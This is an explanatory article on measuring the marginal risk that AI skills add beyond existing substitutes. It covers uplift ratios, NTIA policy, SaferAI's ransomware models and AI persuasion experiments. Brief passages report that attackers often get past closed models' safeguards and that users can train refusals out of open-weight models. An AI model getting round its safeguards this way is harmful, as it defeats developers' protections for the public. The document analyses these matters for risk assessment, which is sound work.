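# Marginal risk of an AI skill: what it adds beyond what attackers could already get

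## What it means for an AI skill to add risk

The marginal risk of an AI skill is the difference between the risk with that skill available and the risk without it. Suppose someone asks an AI model a dangerous technical question, the model answers correctly, and a public library book contains the same answer. How much risk has the model added?

If a person would have found the same information in a book, understood it and done the same thing with it, the model has added no risk, however dangerous the information is. If the person would never have found the book, or would have given up after a few pages, the model has added some risk. Most real cases lie between these. The book takes a day of searching and background reading, while the model takes a minute and also answers follow-up questions. The added risk then depends on whether that day of work would have stopped the person.

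Risk here has its usual technical meaning, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. Absolute risk is the total risk in the world from all sources. The baseline is the situation without the skill. In the library case, that means the same person with the same intentions, the library, and anything else they could have turned to. Counterfactual availability is how far attackers could get equivalent help if the skill did not exist or its developer withheld it. In the library case, it is close to complete for a reader who knows the field and the right search terms, but may be close to nil for someone who does not know what to look for.

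Uplift is how much access to an AI system improves a person's performance on a task. Researchers measure it by comparing people who have the system with people who have only the baseline, such as ordinary internet access. Uplift does not always add marginal risk. A person can do far better on a written test of dangerous knowledge and still be no closer to causing harm, because they cannot complete a later practical step. Marginal risk can also rise when performance on the measured task does not improve. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separates three kinds of uplift in computer attacks: a higher chance that an attack succeeds, a larger number of attacks, and the ability to attack bigger and better defended victims. An AI skill that left the success rate of each attack unchanged would still add risk if one attacker could launch ten attacks in the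 time that one used to take.

"Marginal" here means additional, as in the economist's "marginal cost", rather than small. In an invented example, one kind of attack has a 10 per cent chance of happening in a given year in a world with libraries and search engines, and the chance stays the same after a new model appears. The marginal risk is zero, although the absolute risk is high. Another attack, equally severe, has a yearly chance that rises from 0.1 per cent to 2 per cent when the model appears. Its absolute risk is only a fifth of the first attack's, but 1.9 percentage points of it, nearly all, is marginal risk. Marginal risk can also be negative, if a skill helps defenders more than attackers. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) allowed for this by referring to the extent to which a release would "increase or decrease" a given risk.

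Marginal risk is generally easier to measure than total risk, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). An experimenter can compare two groups of people on one task. Estimating the total chance of, say, a biological attack from every source takes much more work.

### Four choices behind every answer

The answer to the library question depends on the attacker, the task, the alternatives and the date. A professional who already owns the book gains little from a model that repeats it, but a novice may gain a great deal. A model may help with finding a fact but hardly at all with carrying out a whole attack, or the reverse. It may add much to what a library offers, little to what a search engine offers, and nothing to what a rival model offers. The alternatives also change, so a skill that no other tool provided last year may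 be common this year.

People who disagree about the risk of the same model have often made these choices differently without saying so. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), an article from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), notes that the analysis would be very different for individuals or small groups than for state-backed attackers. Baselines also vary widely, and GovAI's list of possible ones includes human performance on the task, the state of the world at some past date, and the company's own previous model. Some developers fix the baseline at a past date and others let it include the newest models, and according to *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, they don't consistently specify which they mean.

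### Open and closed models, safeguards and safety frameworks

Whether an attacker can use a model's skill depends partly on how the developer releases the model. A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numerical values it learns in training. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Many people call these models "open source", though most releases leave out the training data and training code. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets people use the model through an app, a website or a programming interface that accepts requests from other software. Intermediate arrangements include letting customers adapt a closed model without giving them the weights.

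Safeguards are measures a developer takes to limit harmful use or theft of a model. They include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, watching for patterns of abuse, and securing the weights. If a closed model reliably refuses dangerous requests, attackers can't use the skill, so the model adds nothing to what they could already get. In practice refusals are not reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate. The developer of a closed model can at least tighten its safeguards afterwards or cut off a customer.

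The developer of an open-weight model has neither option. Users can train the refusals away, the developer cannot see what they do with the result, and nobody can recall the copies. However, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so at the frontier this risk is concentrated among well-resourced actors. These actors also tend to have the best alternatives, which lowers the marginal risk by an amount that depends on the task.

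A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. At least 12 companies had published or announced one by November 2025, over half of them during that year, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Most of the frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously, and many of their measures are voluntary. Engineers in mature safety-critical industries usually ask how much risk remains after precautions and whether that amount is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes how many AI organisations increasingly ask instead how much risk a model adds to a baseline they choose themselves.

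### How the question entered AI policy

The question of added risk came out of a dispute over open models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) traces the dispute to 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, largely because it feared mass disinformation. OpenAI found no evidence of misuse during the staged release. But in August 2022 Stability AI made the weights of its image generator Stable Diffusion public, users quickly got round the filters, and pornographic images resembling real people spread across the internet without those people's consent. In March 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA language models to researchers under a non-commercial licence. The weights soon leaked, and two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to raise concerns.

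In October 2023, researchers at MIT published a study of what a malicious user could learn from open language models about obtaining pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. They advised policymakers that avoiding the spread of model weights appeared necessary. The study, which Stanford HAI has called "a cautionary tale", did not compare the models' answers with what the same user could find on the internet. RAND, a research institute, and OpenAI then ran studies that did, and neither found that participants with a language model were significantly better at finding the information than participants with the internet alone.

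That criticism is fair on method, though it came from people with a position in the dispute. The Stanford HAI article announced the paper by Kapoor and colleagues, and the paper's co-authors included employees of Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, which publish or host open models. The two follow-up studies also tested the models of their day, and their results do not carry over to later ones. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because pre-release testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

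Also in October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that called for a government report on models with widely available weights. The job went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce. In December, while the report was pending, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argued in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* that the critical question was how much open models increase risk relative to closed models or to older technologies like search engines. They in effect applied the library argument to biological weapons, saying that studies that found "dangerous" information in language models had not acknowledged that Wikipedia and the US National Academies of Sciences offered the same information. Two months later, Kapoor and colleagues turned the question into a six-step framework for assessing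 misuse.

When NTIA asked for public comment in early 2024, the replies generally endorsed this way of putting the question. Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security all recommended looking at marginal risk, and GitHub asked officials to consider "potentially dangerous information in books and via internet search". NTIA adopted the approach with a strict definition. To count as marginal, a risk had to be

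- different in size for open-weight models than for comparable closed ones;
- greater than the risk from smaller AI models and from other technology, such as search engines;
- additional to the risk from weights that developers had already released.

NTIA conceded that current evidence made it difficult to assess any risk against all three conditions, since most research examines models that have already been released. In a July 2024 fact sheet, the agency called for monitoring open models but did not mandate restrictions on them (NTIA, 2024).

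NTIA's definition is narrower than the library question because it covers only the risk that comes from a model being open. If an open model and a closed one both gave a novice the same dangerous help, openness would add nothing, and NTIA would not count the risk as marginal. The skill itself might still add a great deal to what the novice could have learned from books. A finding that open models have low marginal risk is therefore not, by itself, evidence that their skills add little risk.

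The *International AI Safety Report* took the idea beyond the American debate. Its first edition, in January 2025, recorded a "high-level consensus" that the risks of openness should be evaluated as marginal risks. The current definition, in the 2026 edition, also covers closed models. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as how much releasing or deploying a model raises risk above the level that "existing models or other technologies" already create. That baseline includes existing models, so a model released a month after a similar one can add little marginal risk. The 2026 edition therefore warns that small increases from successive releases can add up to a substantial increase in total risk.

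### Classing a capability as risk-increasing

When developers and regulators judge that a capability increases risk, they respond with measures such as more testing, stronger safeguards, a delayed release or keeping the weights private. If they judged by subject matter alone, they would treat a model that repeats a library book like one that coaches a novice past every obstacle, and would burden students and researchers without stopping an attacker. But almost no skill would count as adding risk if they excused every one that has some alternative, because most dangerous tasks are already within some expert's ability.

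Kapoor and colleagues examined two cases that show that an existing alternative does not by itself make the marginal risk low. The marginal risk of open models was low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had capable tools, defenders could use the same tools, and there was no known evidence of malicious users succeeding at it with open models. The marginal risk was considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Forgers had long used Photoshop to make such images, but people with no particular skill could now produce them of a specific person, and victims had already been harmed.

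The verdict on software flaws dates from early 2024. It rested on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues cited growing evidence of attackers using AI in real operations, as well as AI agents that find previously unknown flaws. Defenders also benefit from those agents, so the newer evidence does not by itself reverse the verdict, but anyone classifying the skill now would have to redo the comparison.

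NTIA cautioned that the existence of other, equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model, and said that the risks of both open and closed models need managing. Marginal risk can be low even when absolute risk is high, as in the invented example of the 10 per cent attack, and someone still has to manage the absolute risk.

Whether a model counts as adding risk can depend on choices that a developer's safety framework leaves open. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework's threshold, which a model crosses when it gives "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)" that would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The threshold specifies the attacker and the task, but it names the alternatives only in general terms and gives no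 date, so a reader cannot tell whether last month's open-weight model is among the "other publicly available" tools. The framework also leaves "material" undefined, so two evaluators could get the same results from the same trial and still disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

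## How marginal risk is calculated

To calculate marginal risk, an analyst estimates the risk from an attack twice, with the AI skill and without it, and subtracts. Each estimate multiplies four factors:

*Risk = number of would-be attackers × chance that each attempts the attack × chance of success by the best means available × harm per success*

Types of attacker that differ a lot, such as novices and state agencies, need separate calculations, which the analyst then adds together.

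Suppose there are 1,000 would-be attackers. Without the skill, 10 per cent of them try and 1 per cent of those succeed, which makes 1 success on average. With the skill, 15 per cent try and 3 per cent of those succeed, which makes 4.5 on average. If every success does the same harm, the skill adds the harm of 3.5 successful attacks.

Now suppose a rival company's model already gives attackers almost the same help, so that without the skill 15 per cent try and 2.8 per cent of those succeed. The baseline is then 4.2 successes, so the skill adds only 0.3, although the total with the skill is 4.5 in both cases.

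### How an AI skill changes each factor

A skill has the least direct effect on the number of would-be attackers, since a model that explains chemistry doesn't by itself make anyone want to hurt people. But when the motive is money, making a crime easier can attract people who wouldn't otherwise commit it.

The chance that someone attempts an attack depends on its cost, the risk of getting caught, and how likely it is to work. For crimes that the same people commit repeatedly, analysts instead use the number of attempts per attacker per year, which is easy to overlook. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* points out that companies' safety frameworks typically focus on single events that cause large-scale harm, whereas cybercrime does its damage through many separate incidents.

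The chance of success is based on the best tool available to attackers, because they can choose which one to use. If a model offers a 3 per cent chance and the attacker's existing software offers 5 per cent, a sensible attacker keeps the software and the model adds nothing. The chance can fall if attackers trust a misleading tool or if defenders use the same skill to close security gaps. Harm per success rises if the skill lets attackers target larger victims or do more damage after an attack succeeds.

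Because the factors multiply, two increases together add more than they would separately. In the example, the rise in attempts alone would give 1.5 successes, an increase of 0.5. The rise in the success rate alone would give 3, an increase of 2. Together they add 3.5, and the remaining 1.0 comes from the extra attackers also having the higher success rate.

Each group of attackers needs a separate calculation because those who cause most of the existing risk may gain least from the skill. If the example also includes 20 professionals, half of whom try, with a 40 per cent chance of success, they account for 4 successes without the skill, compared with 1 for the amateurs. Raising the professionals' chance to 42 per cent adds only 0.2 successes, while the skill adds 3.5 among the amateurs.

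### Differences and ratios

Marginal risk can be stated as a difference, here 3.5 extra successes, or as a ratio. The amateurs succeed 4.5 times as often with the skill as without it, but only about 1.07 times as often as they would with the rival's model.

Researchers who measure uplift in experiments often prefer ratios. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a "harmful capability uplift ratio" as the main measure:

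*U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without it*

U compares how well people do with AI to how well others do with web search and other ordinary tools. A U of 1 means no improvement, and a U of 5 means that people with AI do five times as well. Vaccaro and colleagues give a U of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that should worry safety researchers, and they want studies large enough to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting it. They also recommend testing the AI system alone, to find out whether the people contributed anything or just passed on its output.

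A ratio is easy to understand and has no units, which Vaccaro and colleagues count as an advantage because it allows comparison across tasks. Such comparisons work less well than they suggest, partly because the ratio depends on how a scale is numbered. On a quality scale from 1 to 5, a rise from 2 to 4 gives a U of 2. If the same scale runs from 0 to 4, the rise is from 1 to 3 and U is 3. The ratio also has a ceiling when the measure is a success rate. Someone who already succeeds 30 per cent of the time can't reach a U of 5 even if AI makes success certain.

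A large ratio can also reflect a small absolute difference. Suppose one skill raises the chance that an attack succeeds from one in a million to five in a million, and another raises the chance that a different attack succeeds from 40 to 60 per cent. The first has a U of 5 and the second a U of 1.5. But if attackers make 100 attempts of each kind a year, the first skill adds 0.0004 successes a year on average and the second adds 20.

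Catastrophic harm can reverse the order again. If the rare attack would cost $1 trillion and the common one $1 million, the first skill adds $400 million a year in expected harm and the second adds $20 million. U includes only the change in the odds, so the calculation must also include the harm per success.

If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio's denominator is zero and U becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the highest level of scrutiny. An infinite U is a sensible reason to investigate further but a poor estimate of risk, because U is infinite whether AI enables one novice in a hundred or all of them. No successes in a small trial is also weak evidence that the true rate is zero. If none of 20 people succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent.

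### The six steps of Kapoor, Bommasani and co-authors

An experiment usually measures only the chance of success, or something that stands in for it. The framework that Kapoor and colleagues published in 2024 covers more of the calculation, though in words rather than numbers. They adapted it from threat modelling, the method that security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. It has six steps:

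1. Identify the threat: the kind of misuse, how someone would carry it out, and which attackers with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical ones such as spam filters and legal ones such as criminal penalties.
4. Present evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the added risk.
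6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Steps 2 and 3 describe the world without the skill, and step 4 compares it with the world with the skill. Step 5 is necessary because defenders react. A calculation that changes the attackers' tools but not the defences may overstate the risk that remains a year later.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to fake sexual images of real people and judged the marginal risk considerable. The existing risk was already serious, since a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women with older techniques. When they assessed ease of defence, they concluded that stopping the spread of general image models was not feasible, because many of them run on an ordinary laptop or phone. They thought it was feasible to act against models tailored to make such images and against the images themselves.

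They also checked seven earlier studies, one for each type of misuse, and found six incomplete. All seven identified a threat, but the studies of phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons contained no evidence of marginal risk. Three studies left out existing defences, and four left out uncertainties and assumptions. The MIT study of pandemic pathogens lacked four of the six steps.

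Kapoor and colleagues said that an incomplete study may be right about what a model can do but still be insufficient, on its own, to show that the model adds risk. They also acknowledged that the framework does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. The framework also does not produce a total, so two people who complete all six steps can still disagree about whether the added risk is large.

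### SaferAI's risk models

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, tried to produce such totals. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025) sets out the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

The researchers first chose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. Their categories allow 560 combinations, which they cut to nine, ranging from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by the best-equipped states. They kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so the share of the nine that show uplift is not an estimate for cybercrime as a whole.

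Next they break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. To estimate the chance of success, they divide an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and multiply together the chances of completing each step.

The third stage is the baseline, a world in which AI gives attackers negligible help. SaferAI took the baseline figures from incident reports, industry surveys and police data, and had a specialist review each model. The published example covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. In these attacks, criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment.

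| Factor | Most likely value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | estimated for each step |
| Ransom per success | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per success | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |

The ransom figure is an average that allows for the roughly 70 per cent of victims who don't pay. If ten groups each make 200 attempts a year, 6.4 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success causes about $0.8 million in damage, the total is about $102 million a year. As a check, SaferAI scaled its implied ransom income up to all ransomware criminals and got about $600 million a year, compared with an industry estimate of $813 million in actual payments in 2024. These totals are close enough to suggest that the baseline is roughly the right size, although errors in separate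 factors could still cancel out.

Because this baseline leaves AI out, the method estimates all the risk that AI adds. This estimate corresponds to the 3.5 in the example of 1,000 attackers. A company would need a different baseline to find out what its new model adds beyond existing models.

For the world with AI, the researchers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to link a model's abilities to the four factors. Cybench has 40 exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. The "state of the art" in the study dates from autumn 2025, when the best models solved 55 per cent of the Cybench tasks and 12.5 per cent of the BountyBench tasks. SaferAI also modelled "saturation", a hypothetical AI system that can reliably solve every task.

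There is no data linking benchmark scores to the number of successful crimes, so SaferAI asked experts. It approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They were given a series of increasingly hard tasks. For each task, they estimated what each factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve that task and all the easier ones. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those limits. They then discussed their reasoning and estimated again. This is a version of the Delphi method, which engineers and regulators have long used in fields such as nuclear safety.

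One scenario required 50 estimates from each expert in each round, so the human panel covered only the ransomware scenario in the table. For the other eight, SaferAI had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five security experts with different backgrounds. One human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

The last stage is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each time, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert considered plausible, and multiplies the values. For the ransomware scenario, 100,000 repetitions give a distribution of possible annual damage, including how likely very high damage is.

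### What the cyber models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the AI systems of autumn 2025 than without AI. Amateur phishing had the largest proportional increase. Saturating the benchmarks raised the estimates further. Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more from AI.

Several factors contributed to the increases. Because the factors multiply, SaferAI calculates each one's share of the increase by comparing the logarithms of their growth. In the example of 1,000 attackers, attempts grew 1.5-fold and the success rate tripled, so attempts account for 27 per cent of the increase and the success rate for 73 per cent. The largest contributor varied across SaferAI's scenarios, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. The simulated experts attributed this to limited infrastructure and the greater danger of police attention.

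For the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' most likely figure for annual damage with the AI of the time was $103 million, with a range from about $9 million to $1.7 billion. With AI that saturated the benchmarks, it was $196 million, with a range from $30 million to $2.9 billion. Subtracting the $102 million baseline from the $103 million doesn't show how much damage AI adds, because the baseline is a product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose average is well above the peak. SaferAI compared averages with averages and found that AI increased the damage.

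Expected damage fell in two scenarios, top-level state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools could slow down or mislead such capable attackers. That is possible, but SaferAI also identified a cause in its arithmetic. To average quantities such as the number of attackers, it adds the lowest value, four times the most likely value and the highest value, then divides by six. Values of 1, 10 and 40 give an average of 13.5, while values of 5, 10 and 15 give 10. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, so the average could fall by a quarter even if the best guess stayed the same. The two negative results are therefore weak evidence that AI made those attackers less dangerous.

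### How far to trust the estimates

The ransomware scenario is the only one that both panels estimated. The simulated experts' estimates of the chance of success at each step were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70 per cent lower. These gaps compounded, and in some comparisons the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated panel's. SaferAI concluded that the results for the other eight scenarios may be too low. That would follow if the human experts were right, which nobody has been able to check.

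The human experts also disagreed with one another, especially about quantities and about AI systems more capable than any that existed. People who know their estimates are far from the consensus should give wider ranges, but the correlation between distance from the consensus and width of range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert had ignored the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Modest errors compound when factors are multiplied. If each of four factors is twice its true value, their product is 16 times its true value.

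SaferAI tested its review of the baseline. Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a model, along with the reasons for them, before sending it to a specialist, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved one specialist and figures about familiar kinds of attack, so it doesn't show that experts can predict the effect of an AI system that doesn't exist yet.

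The models assume that attackers have full use of the AI system, with no working safeguards, and that defenders don't respond with new measures. Both assumptions raise the estimates. However, the method probably understates rare and extremely costly attacks. It also doesn't model how a higher chance of success attracts more attackers, and this omission lowers the estimates. Suppose there are two equally likely cases, one with 10 attackers who each have a 1 per cent chance of success and one with 30 who each have a 3 per cent chance. The expected number of successes is 0.5, but multiplying the average number of attackers by the average chance gives only 0.4. Drawing all the factors from one expert at a time preserves only part of this link.

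SaferAI advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers, but argues that they are still useful because critics can identify which estimate they reject. For example, someone who thinks $102 million is too high can dispute the estimate of ten criminal groups or the 6.4 per cent figure. It is harder to dispute a statement that the risk is "significant" in this way.

Other researchers have asked experts for the totals directly. In GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, experts estimated the damage from worms, programs that spread by themselves between computers, with and without a particular AI capability being widely available. With the capability available, their median estimate of the chance that at least one attack would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. GovAI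 considered all of these figures highly uncertain because the sample was small and the evidence fragmentary. Asking for totals saves experts from making dozens of separate estimates, but makes it harder to find out why they disagree.

Suitable experts are hard to find for both approaches, since few people know both AI and the kind of attack in question. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) says that groups of human experts disagree so much that their estimates are an uncertain standard for judging simulated ones. In an earlier study that *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites, language models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's.

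The difficulty is greater for biological weapons. Cybersecurity experts can start from decades of incident records, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that biosecurity has no comparable database, so a panel must reason about attacks that have never happened. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years still sets an upper limit on the risk. That limit helps in estimating the baseline, but it is much less useful for estimating the risk once attackers have a skill that nobody had during those years.

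## Substitutes: experts, search engines, existing software and other models

An attacker with several ways to do a task will usually choose the one that takes the least money and effort, as long as it works well enough. A new source of help therefore adds only its advantage over the best source the attacker already had. We call this comparison the substitution test.

When attackers compare an AI model with its substitutes, they weigh time, effort and the risk of getting caught as well as money. Suppose a fraudster expects to make $2,000 from a scam. Preparing it by the best old method costs $500, including the value of working time, and an AI model cuts that to $50. The fraudster would have gone ahead anyway, so the model adds $450 to the profit and nothing to the victim's loss. If the old method had cost $2,500, the scam would not have been worth trying without the model, so the model would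 be responsible for the whole crime. If a rival model could already do the job for $60, the new model would save the fraudster only $10 and change almost nothing.

### Where substitutes fall short

Few existing sources are perfect substitutes for an AI model. A source that can do the same job may still do it worse in at least eight ways.

| Dimension | Example of a shortfall |
|---|---|
| Money | A consultant charges more than the attacker can pay. |
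| Time | Searching and reading take so long that the opportunity passes. |
| Prior skill | Only trained readers can follow the manual. |
| Reliability | A forum post is wrong, and the attacker can't tell. |
| Troubleshooting | The attacker has nobody to ask when a step goes wrong. |
| Secrecy | An accomplice knows about the plan and may talk. |
| Scale | One expert can work on only a few attacks at a time. |
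| Willingness | An expert refuses to help or goes to the police. |

Money, time and secrecy mostly affect whether someone attempts an attack, while skill, reliability and troubleshooting mostly affect whether it succeeds. Scale affects how many attempts one attacker can make. AI models have their own shortfalls, because they make mistakes and refuse some requests, and a company that runs a model on its own computers can see what customers ask for.

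The best substitute also depends on the attacker. An intelligence agency can pay almost any price but cares a lot about secrecy, while a teenage fraudster may have little money and not think about secrecy at all.

### Search engines

A search engine is free, fast and open to everyone, so people mention it more often than any other substitute. But it only finds information. The user has to know what to look for, judge which results are right, combine them and apply them to the specific case.

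Attackers can still have a lot of work to do after a software flaw becomes public. When a company announces a fix, attackers also learn that the flaw exists. To use it, they have to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, before most users install the fix. *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested how quickly its Mythos Preview model could do this. The researchers chose flaws in the Firefox browser and the core of Microsoft Windows that had become public in January and February, after the models' training knowledge ended, so a model was unlikely to be recalling an exploit it had seen. Mythos Preview produced working exploits in hours, a job that used to take weeks.

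Attackers with a search engine and attackers with the model start from the same public facts. But if most users install a fix within two weeks, cutting the time to write an exploit from three weeks to three hours would make it ready before most targets are protected. Anthropic's tests of its own model don't show that criminals have used it to write exploits. Defenders read the same public information and can reduce the added risk by installing fixes sooner.

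Public information can also go unused because studying it isn't worth an attacker's time. Many organisations have unusual computer systems, for example, but few attackers would bother to read the published documentation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on cases the company had disrupted since December 2025, argues that this obscurity no longer protects anyone, because AI makes unfamiliar systems easy to understand. This is the company's interpretation of its cases rather than a measured comparison, and in some of them existing software did part of the work. One criminal downloaded 1.8 million publicly available Android apps and used an existing scanner to search them for passwords and access keys that programmers had left in the code.

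### Human experts

Human experts often give better help than any other existing substitute, because they can answer follow-up questions, notice mistakes and adapt advice to the situation. But they are expensive, can work on only a few things at once, and may refuse the request or report the person asking.

Persuasion is one of the few tasks on which researchers have tested AI directly against highly skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released June 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Most of the team works at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, or the University of Oxford.

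In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic. The persuasive effect is the difference in final agreement between participants whose partner tried to persuade them and the control group.

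The AI models, from four companies, competed against random members of the public, 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
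|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

In every row the AI's own effect is about 13 points, but how much it adds depends on what it replaces. A campaign that would otherwise have hired elite debaters gains 4.6 points per conversation, while one that could not have afforded any conversations gains all 13.

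The AI's lead came mostly from speed and volume. Debaters wrote an average of 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. After 43 debaters had spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, the AI still led by 4.1 points. But when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limits also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, so a dishonest campaign would not need accurate claims to persuade people.

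The human competitors worked under restrictions that real campaign workers don't face. To keep AI-written text out of the human messages, the researchers blocked copying and pasting, and people couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A canvasser who could paste from a file of prepared answers would be faster, so the study may overstate the AI's lead over the people a campaign could hire.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. Compared with a control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

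Most of the effect on opinions faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new gift. A campaign to change opinions permanently would therefore lose most of its gains, but this decay doesn't matter to a scammer who needs only one payment today.

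These results seem to contradict an influential argument that AI adds little to misinformation. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) pointed out in *Misinformation reloaded?* that false stories were already plentiful, free and easy to make, yet the average internet user saw very few of them. A small group of very active users, who tended to distrust institutions or hold strong partisan views, saw most of them. More false stories would not make anyone else want them or give people more time to read them.

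Simon, Altay and Mercier gave similar answers to the fears that AI would make misinformation more convincing or more personal. Forgers could already use Photoshop, and most people read far more reliable news than misinformation. AI would therefore have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable news for the overall effect to favor misinformation. AI also didn't reduce the main expense of personalized messages, which was reaching people. The evidence came mostly from wealthy democracies, and they acknowledged that the effect might be worse elsewhere. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) later reviewed the 2024 elections and concluded that the large effects people had predicted did not happen.

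Their argument about substitutes holds for finished content such as posts and articles. False stories were already cheap, adequate and nearly unlimited, so a new supply adds little. But Photoshop was a much weaker substitute for AI image tools when people wanted fake sexual images and lacked the skill to make them.

Skilled persuasive conversation was also scarcer than false stories. Anyone could copy a false story to a million readers at almost no cost, but a conversation occupied a skilled person for as long as it lasted. The canvassers in the study were paid £140 an hour, so a 14-minute conversation cost about £33. In 2023 Simon, Altay and Mercier briefly considered chatbots that might befriend people and then feed them misinformation, but set the idea aside as "entirely speculative". By 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues could cite reports of political campaigns and covert influence operations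 using AI for two-way conversations with the public.

The point about reaching people still holds, because the participants were paid volunteers, whereas a real campaign has to persuade strangers to reply and keep replying. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that exposure may matter more than persuasiveness, and say that researchers still need to find out how often AI replaces another persuader and how often it starts a conversation that would not otherwise have happened. Until they do, the study is much stronger evidence of added risk in settings where people already exchange messages with strangers, such as fundraising and some scams, than in elections.

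### Existing software

Attackers automated much of their work long before language models existed. Programs that scan networks, guess passwords and look for known flaws are available for free, partly because security staff use them to test their own systems.

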